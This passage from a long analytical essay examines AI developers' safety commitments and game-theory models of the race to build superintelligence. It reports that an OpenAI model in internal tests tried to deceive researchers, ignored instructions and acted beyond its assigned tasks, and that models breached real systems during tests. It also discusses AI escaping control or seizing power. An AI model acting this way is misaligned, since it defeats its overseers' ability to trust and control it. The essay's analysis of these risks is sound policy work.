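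| 3.1, April 2026 | Stated that it may still pause in cases the policy does not cover | Clarification |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required it to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where all regular staff had been entitled to them | Some of the information is very sensitive, and the company is growing |

Anthropic cites other developers as the reason for only one of these changes, the one that removed its promise to pause. It describes a collective action problem. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adopted ambitious standards for the industry but said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to Firstpost, it also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition"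 and a lack of effective regulation.

The timing of version 2.2 is also somewhat suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The stated reason may be sound, but when a company changes a requirement just before having to meet it, people may suspect that it did so because of the launch date.

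The policy now contains two promises to delay models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

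The first promise would rarely apply in a race as close as the current one, where Fable 5.2's public lead lasted about a week. The second would no longer apply if even one competitor were careless. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. In that case, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

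Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause requires proof that a rival has acted carelessly, while Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected a rival to do so. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers conclude the company broke its commitments. Mowshowitz thinks The Wall Street Journal oversimplified, but was not wrong, when it blamed competitive pressure.

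The new policy has some merit. If Anthropic would not have kept its promise to pause, the public is better off knowing. The company has now committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its board and an independent trust must both approve going ahead when the case for doing so rests largely on the dangers that rivals create anyway. Outsiders get more information under this policy, but they can no longer hold the company to a promise to pause.

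### When companies held back

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

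The decision counts against the idea that competition always overrides safety concerns, though OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so its customers already had something new. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to abandon the launch. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and roughly caught up with Anthropic again. At least one leading company has therefore abandoned a major launch without losing its place, which weakens the claim that no company can.

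Anthropic similarly released its Mythos model only to selected organisations. The company gave up sales to the public, but it could still use the model for its own research. Holding back a release therefore sets a company back much less in the race than holding back training does.

For that reason, OpenAI's conduct in August is better evidence of restraint. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the first warnings about Astra, it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. No agreement obliged its rivals to do the same. OpenAI says it used the two weeks to make its systems safer by attacking its own research environments to find weaknesses, fixing those weaknesses and extending its monitoring. But it acted after a public embarrassment, so this is little evidence of what the company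 would do before one.

Amodei argues more generally that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one would behave. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

### Practices that spread, and how outsiders grade them

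Companies sometimes adopt each other's safety practices. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's rules influenced how it chooses which risks to track. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead notes that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share safety information, although he thinks fear of antitrust law discourages closer cooperation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported that its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

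Anthropic hopes that companies will compete to be safer, in a "race to the top". In its policy, it promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so is no more burdensome than it was for the competitor, but it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime. Most of the practices that have spread so far are reports, tests and information sharing, which don't slow a company down much. A more demanding test will be whether rivals copy Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Laws also spread practices. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union.

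The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, compares companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from far more capable AI.

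The companies at the front of the race, which compete hardest with one another, received the best grades. That doesn't fit a simple rule that more competition means less safety. Companies that are behind may cut more corners to catch up, or the leaders may have more money and face more scrutiny. The index also gives credit for what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. The grades were published before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and before the break-in at Hugging Face.

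### Telling competition from other causes

A company can neglect safety for reasons that have nothing to do with its rivals. Its managers may misjudge where the danger lies or believe that the risk is small, or nobody may yet know how to make the system safe. Slowing the race would do little to change either belief, and it would help with the missing techniques only if researchers used the time to find them.

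OpenAI's monitoring before July shows how hard it can be to tell why a company left a gap in its safety measures. The company had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. Within four weeks of disclosing the break-in, it had a much broader system, so a lack of technique was probably not the main obstacle. It may have misjudged which work was dangerous or been unwilling to give up the computing power for more monitoring, and the public record fits either explanation.

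By contrast, a lack of safety techniques is plainly part of the wider problem, as Pachocki and Hubinger have both acknowledged, and money and goodwill alone would not fix it. Optimism is the hardest cause to detect from outside, because a confident company and a frightened one may publish the same assurances. Private risk estimates, written down before a launch, would help tell the two apart.

If competition is the cause, safety decisions should follow the rivals' calendar. Testing would become shorter when a competitor was about to launch and longer when the company was comfortably ahead. Misjudgement and optimism would produce lapses at any time. To check this, an investigator would need a dated record for each model:

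- when training finished, when testers gained access and how much time they asked for
- when managers set the release date, whether they moved it and what they knew then about rivals' plans
- how much staff time and computing power went to safety work, and which requests managers refused

The companies already hold most of this information. Under its policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors only when it uses their behaviour to justify accepting a high risk. Embedded evaluators could collect the rest if their terms of access let them see how managers chose a release date as well as how the model behaved.

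Outsiders can test whether competition explains a developer's neglect of safety by looking at how it responds to rules that would also bind its rivals. A developer that neglects safety only because its rivals do should welcome such rules. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. If he is right, this suggests that competition among American companies isn't the whole explanation for any neglect of safety at OpenAI. OpenAI might reply that a state law wouldn't bind its Chinese competitors, or that the proposals were badly drafted. Neither reply would apply to a well-drafted rule that also bound Chinese developers.

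## Working out the payoffs: what the models of the race show

Whether a developer gives up speed for safety depends on what it would gain by winning, what it would lose if a rival won, and how dangerous the race itself is. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can combine these factors in one model. The model gives each party a few options and assigns a number to how good or bad each outcome would be for that party. It can show what would have to be true for a party to race, and so what a proposal would have to change. It can't predict what Washington, Beijing or OpenAI will do, because the numbers are invented.

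### Capability, safety and enmity

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

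Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is high, the teams usually differ a lot in capability and gain little by skimping on precautions. If μ is close to zero, they are almost equally capable, so the most reckless team wins and every team abandons its precautions.

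Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. They do this for three cases: each team knows nobody's capability, only its own, or everybody's. In 2013 a laboratory could count its staff and computers and still not know its own capability, because it didn't know how hard the problem was.

### How much safety a lead can buy

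The case in which everybody's capability is public has the simplest solution. Suppose there are two teams, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. The follower compares two options:

- It can overtake with a safety level just under s − D. Its expected payoff is then almost s − D.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the follower, so the follower expects s(1 − e).

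The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e, up to 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
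| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.2 and expect a payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2.

Halving enmity therefore raises the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead does. Policies such as export controls can lengthen a lead but also antagonise the rival. If the lead D rose from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity e rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would still be 0.4.

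D is the lead as a share of the time a team would save by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions took a year, America's average lead of seven months over China would give a D of about 0.58, while a one-month lead between two American companies would give about 0.08. Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, but the comparison suggests that rivalry among American companies may lead to fewer precautions than rivalry with China, unless the companies' enmity toward each other is much lower.

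### Why more rivals and more information can add danger

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams matters, and extra teams tend to narrow it. The average gap falls from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five.

Extra teams also add danger when nobody knows anything, for a different reason. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is xse/μ. It also adds a risk of x in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, those are 1/n of all cases, so its expected loss is x/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). As n grows, each team is less likely to suffer from its own recklessness but gains just as much from it, so the balance falls at a lower level of safety.

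The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every column, teams are safest when they are ignorant of capabilities. In the columns for two teams, ignorant teams already choose complete safety, so learning one another's capabilities can't make a team that is far ahead any safer, and it leads teams that are close together to cut corners on safety.

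There are exceptions. Having more teams can be slightly safer if each knows only its own capability, because mainly the weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two such teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Making capabilities public can also be safer than keeping them private when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private.

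In this model the highest score always wins, however narrow the margin. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) vary how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning a race to deploy a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves that chance more. They also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart and harder when they discover they are close. The same disclosure could therefore calm the race between the United States and China and intensify the race among American companies, which are closer together.

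*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A capable follower facing a bitter enemy may use it before then.

Inspection can still be useful, because an inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped training reassures the other side. But the same visit may also reveal that the rival is only a month behind, which may alarm that side.

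### One game that can become three

In the 2013 model, the teams choose how careful to be. Governments more often argue about whether to race at all, which a simpler game can represent. Two states each choose to race or hold back. A win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a catastrophe −1 to both states, whoever causes it. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability q. If both race, a catastrophe has probability p, and if there is none, each state has an even chance of winning.

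A state that races alone gets 1 with probability 1 − q and −1 with probability q, which averages 1 − 2q. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| What a state does | Its average payoff | q = 0.2, p = 0.3 | q = 0.3, p = 0.4 | q = 0.2, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the rival holds back | 1 − 2q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Holds back, as does the rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Races, as does the rival | 0.5 − 1.5p | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
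| Holds back while the rival races | −q | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Name of the game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

With risks of 0.2 and 0.3, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 if the rival holds back, and 0.05 instead of −0.2 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.05 each, though they would get 0.5 each if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

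With risks of 0.3 and 0.4, a state that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, because its payoff is 0.5 rather than the 0.4 it would get by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it prefers to race, because its payoff is −0.1 rather than −0.3. This game is a stag hunt, and a state should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

With risks of 0.2 and 0.6, each state wants to do the opposite of the other. A state does best by racing alone, but if its rival is certain to race, it loses 0.2 by holding back and 0.4 by racing. This is the game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state tries to convince the other that it will never stop, and if both commit themselves, both get the worst result.

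Two comparisons determine which game the states are in. If its rival holds back, a state does better by racing than by holding back only if q is below 25 per cent. If its rival races, it does better by racing only if p is below (1 + 2q)/3, which is about 47 per cent when q is 20 per cent. If both risks are above these limits, as when q is 30 per cent and p is 60 per cent, neither state wants to race, whatever the other does.

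The values of winning, losing and catastrophe are the same in all three cases, and only the risks differ. Two advisers could agree about what a Chinese victory would mean and still recommend opposite policies, because one puts the risk of racing alone at 20 per cent and the other at 30. The dispute over which game describes the race is therefore largely about risk.

The results also depend on the value assigned to each outcome. If a catastrophe were nine times as bad as a win is good, racing alone would be a mistake at any risk above 5 per cent. If a government thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe, the game of chicken above becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because giving way no longer leaves it better off.

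### Whether states would prefer restraint

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The paper starts from two assumptions shared by people who want America to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

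A state that expected its rival to gain such an advantage would have reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. The advantage would also depend on a jump in capability too fast for other states to match, and developers would find it hardest to keep control during such a jump. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions. In the two-state game, war and loss of control raise q and p, and the danger to democracy makes winning worth less, so racing becomes less attractive.

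The argument is weakest on how large the risks must be. Katzke and Futerman say that both powers would prefer not to build superintelligence if the chance of these disasters is "non-negligible". But in the two-state game, the risk of racing alone has to exceed 25 per cent, or 5 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a win is good.

Their own example shows the problem. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with survival would therefore build it. An agreement would change that decision only if it convinced the government that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent.

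They argue more convincingly that verification can be imperfect, because states need less confidence in each other when mutual restraint is much better than mutual racing. The two-state game supports this. With risks of 0.3 and 0.4, a state has to be 67 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, but if a catastrophe is twice as bad, 20 per cent is enough. The illustrative payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* require only 11 per cent, if the second number in each cell of its table is the row player's. The usual reading, with the row player's number first, wouldn't give a stag hunt. So an agreement needs less inspection when states have more to fear from racing.

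In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The model also includes the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage and how easily chance can overturn a lead.

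Suppose the states are equal, the winner takes everything and chance plays a small part. The formulas then give these results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

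The results change when one state is well ahead. If its lead is twice the advantage that a state gains by racing, the leader prefers to pause however small C is. But if the leader pauses, the follower still races unless C is above about 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues based the 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on that scale. The assumption about pausing is more doubtful. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The model's choice is therefore between a reckless race and a careful one. A moratorium that left superintelligence unbuilt for decades would deprive both states of its benefits, and one that expired before researchers had solved the safety problem would still leave some risk.

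They also argue that governments have come to see loss of control as a worse outcome, citing opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and the new government safety institutes. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not that the worry outweighs what governments hope to gain. The US Treasury Secretary puts the winner's advantage close to its maximum when he says that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead.

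### When companies would slow down for profit

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two companies that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can set its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below 1. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's capability increases.

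The result depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last, as in a stag hunt.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but an all-out race can't.

Two companies that pace together give up growth of 1 − g, and each unit of shared growth is worth α − β to them. The lower limit is the value of that lost growth. If the danger is smaller, the companies wouldn't slow down even if they trusted each other perfectly. Above the upper limit, a company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

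Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. If safety research moves at half the companies' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes companies more willing to pace, because they give up less growth by waiting for it. On this account, government funding for safety research also reduces the growth companies lose by holding back.

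The companies in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the danger is far larger than the public would accept. Their willingness to race therefore isn't evidence that racing is safe. Fudenberg and Koh also show that hidden internal models make pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices.

Another paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), qualifies the idea that greater danger brings greater restraint. In one version of its model, the danger continues after companies stop developing. Companies then hold back more if further development would increase the danger faster, but a high level of existing danger doesn't add to their restraint. Companies that already face a severe risk have little future left to protect, so they lose little by adding slightly more risk.

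The two-state game behaves similarly. The stag hunt with risks of 0.3 and 0.4 assumes that mutual restraint is safe. If a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe remained, perhaps from existing models or a third country, mutual restraint would be worth only 0.35. Racing alone would still be worth 0.4, so the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Warnings that disaster is likely whatever anyone does may therefore weaken the case for holding back.

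### Experiments with people and with language models

These models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race for small sums of money. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the task. Each played one company in a pair and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

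Two Safe players earned 1 unit each per round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

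Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe could expect about 99, even with the maximum risk at 90 per cent. But if both always chose Unsafe at that level of risk, each could expect only about 7.

From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but participants were no more careful at 90. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

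The rival's last move mattered more. In the main analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled after the rival had done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. In the fullest version of the analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' opening moves (p = 0.113). Both findings came from analyses planned after the main predictions had failed. In the type of analysis planned beforehand, even the effect of the rival's last move fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

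The experiment is also an imperfect match for the AI race, because a setback hurt only the winner. In the theoretical models, a catastrophe hurts everyone, which is the main reason for rivals to cooperate. Still, people in the experiment treated a 60 and a 90 per cent risk alike, so persuading governments that the danger is greater may change their behaviour less than the theory predicts. Visible restraint by a rival may change it more than predicted.

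Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

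A model could come close to the human average and still play differently from people. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. People's sequences fell into all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. The researchers also calculated what players would do if they reliably copied the strategy with the highest payoff. Such players would choose Unsafe about 98 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Neither the people nor the language models changed their choices so sharply.

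In races among three to five companies, the effect of falling behind depended on the instructions. When the instructions did not describe the executive it was playing, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when leading and 33 per cent when last. When they described a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

It isn't clear that language models understand the game well enough for such results to mean much. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, but only when the letter P, rather than Q, stood for Safe. The wording and the choice of model are therefore likely to affect the outcome when analysts use language models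 to simulate governments in an AI race.

### One winner, unified states and known risks

Most of these models assume that the race ends once one competitor wins. That is doubtful even between companies, whose public leads have been short. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence, which would add to the risk of catastrophe.

Cooperation becomes much easier when the gap between winning and losing is smaller. Suppose the winner in the two-state game gets 0.7 and the loser 0.3, instead of 1 and 0. With risks of 0.2 and 0.3, racing alone is worth only 0.36, less than the 0.5 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which a state needs to be only about 7 per cent sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore partly replace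 penalties for cheating. People who believe the first superintelligence would decide everything will doubt that such a promise could be credible, because the winner could break it.

The models of international races also treat each state as one person with one set of aims. A president may gain from a lead before the next election and leave office before any disaster, as Roussel and colleagues note of the American electoral cycle. A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does to others. A country may therefore be in a stag hunt with its rival while its companies are in a prisoner's dilemma with one another. In that case, an agreement between governments would work only if each could restrain its own companies.

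The assumption that everyone knows the risks and agrees on them is probably the least realistic. When states disagree, one state's optimism can be enough to start a race that the other thinks is a mistake. Suppose one state believes the risks are 0.3 and 0.4, so it would hold back if its rival did. The other believes they are 0.2 and 0.3, so it races whatever happens. The more cautious state expects this and races too, because it estimates its payoff at −0.1 if it races and −0.3 if it holds back.

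Good evidence about the risks could therefore change which game the two sides are playing, particularly if they produced it together, so that neither could dismiss it as the other's propaganda. But if the evidence showed that the danger was small, a state that had been holding back out of fear would have a reason to race.

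## Testing the claim that racing is unavoidable

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a state that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too. People who call the AI race unavoidable claim to have that certainty. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, whatever any one party does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
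3. No party can trust the others to stop.
4. So a party that holds back changes only who wins.

Anyone who would rather win than lose should then race.

The heads of the leading companies have done much to spread the belief that somebody will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects their forecasts. Amodei thought that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI three to five years away. These men sell AI, so the number of AGI projects is better evidence. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 such projects in 37 countries. As chips and methods improve, smaller groups will be able to do what only the largest companies can do now.

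Aschenbrenner is the best-known defender of the claim about a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such an advantage as one large enough for its owner to achieve "complete world domination". The best argument for expecting one is that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of months into an enormous gap in capability.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raised the point about trust in response to an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Roussel and colleagues report that the think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. It concluded that if America stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

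Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building frontier AI first. They therefore treat who wins the race as the most important question.

### What "somebody will build it" leaves open

Somebody may well build superintelligence eventually, but a government deciding whether to race needs to know when. If it would arrive in 2028 with a race and in 2033 without one, holding back affects who builds it first and also gives people five more years to prepare.

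Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why those years could matter. If racing doubles the pace of development, each generation of models is at the frontier for half as long, so safety researchers have half the time to study it, and to use it as an assistant, before a more dangerous one replaces it. Some of the other work can't go faster. Legislators need time to debate, and a better AI model would not by itself persuade China that it need not attack the winner of a race.

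Defenders of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI progress also slows safety research. This is a good argument against stopping while models are too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but it gives little support for rushing to build more advanced models when researchers have barely begun to understand the ones they have.

Inventions have often arrived long after they became possible. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas mentions the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving but appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. But nobody saw sawmills as a military threat, so these delays are weak evidence about technologies that rivals are competing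 to build.

Nuclear power is a more useful example because the delay reinforced itself. The research group AI Impacts studied it in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Safety rules raised the cost of building a plant in the United States about tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply, which kept the cost high. AI may not work this way, since a company can improve its models privately while selling very little.

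AI development may also become harder to restrain over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will one day let developers go beyond today's frontier without giant data centres. The claim that somebody will build superintelligence is therefore much stronger over several decades than over the next few years, while only a handful of companies have enough chips.

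### How long a winner would stay ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this view, the winner has to be far ahead, not just first to a particular level, and the followers can do several things to prevent such a lead.

Followers in the race can steal the leader's model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. They thought that no quick fix would get a company to level four. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* concludes that authoritarian states need not develop advanced AI themselves if they can acquire and modify somebody else's. A follower that can't steal the model may sabotage the project or, if desperate,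 fire missiles at the data centres.

A winner would also need a plan for using its lead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, challenges supporters of a race to say what America would do with a one-year lead. America could hack Chinese projects on a huge scale, bomb them, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of fast growth. The first two options risk war, and the other two leave China free to catch up.

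The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 until 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but no president was willing to. America had few bombs for most of that time, so its advantage may never have been decisive, but a four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever made still ended in a stand-off.

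People who expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly, object that followers would have no time to react if the winner went from level 16 to level 30 in a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that control would also be most likely to fail during such a leap, and then no government would have the advantage. This risk lowers the value of winning but doesn't eliminate it. A government that saw even a 10 per cent chance of a rival's permanent victory would take it seriously.

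### Winning without control

Grace (2023) pointed out in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. If the first superintelligence escapes control, it hardly matters whether that happens in the United States or China.

Controlling AI wouldn't remove every danger either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Making AI obedient prevents only the first, in which an AI with goals of its own seizes power. Somebody in control of an obedient AI could still use it to rule the world, and a frightened rival could start a war to prevent that. Rapid disruption could make institutions fail one after another. People could also hand over more and more decisions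 to obedient machines until they no longer governed themselves.

Supporters of racing can accept all of this and still prefer that a careful developer gets there first. But Aschenbrenner plans to use part of America's lead for safety, and a lead so fragile that America must race to keep it would leave little time for that. If the lead is large enough to leave time for safety, America can slow down now. The plan works best for a leader that races first and stops at the right moment, and it would have to stop just when victory seemed closest.

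### Is the rival certain to race?

The defence of racing therefore comes to rest on the claim that rivals won't stop. *Against racing to AGI* approaches this by revising the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma in stages. The numbers show what one of two states gets from each outcome:

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the prize | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
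|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
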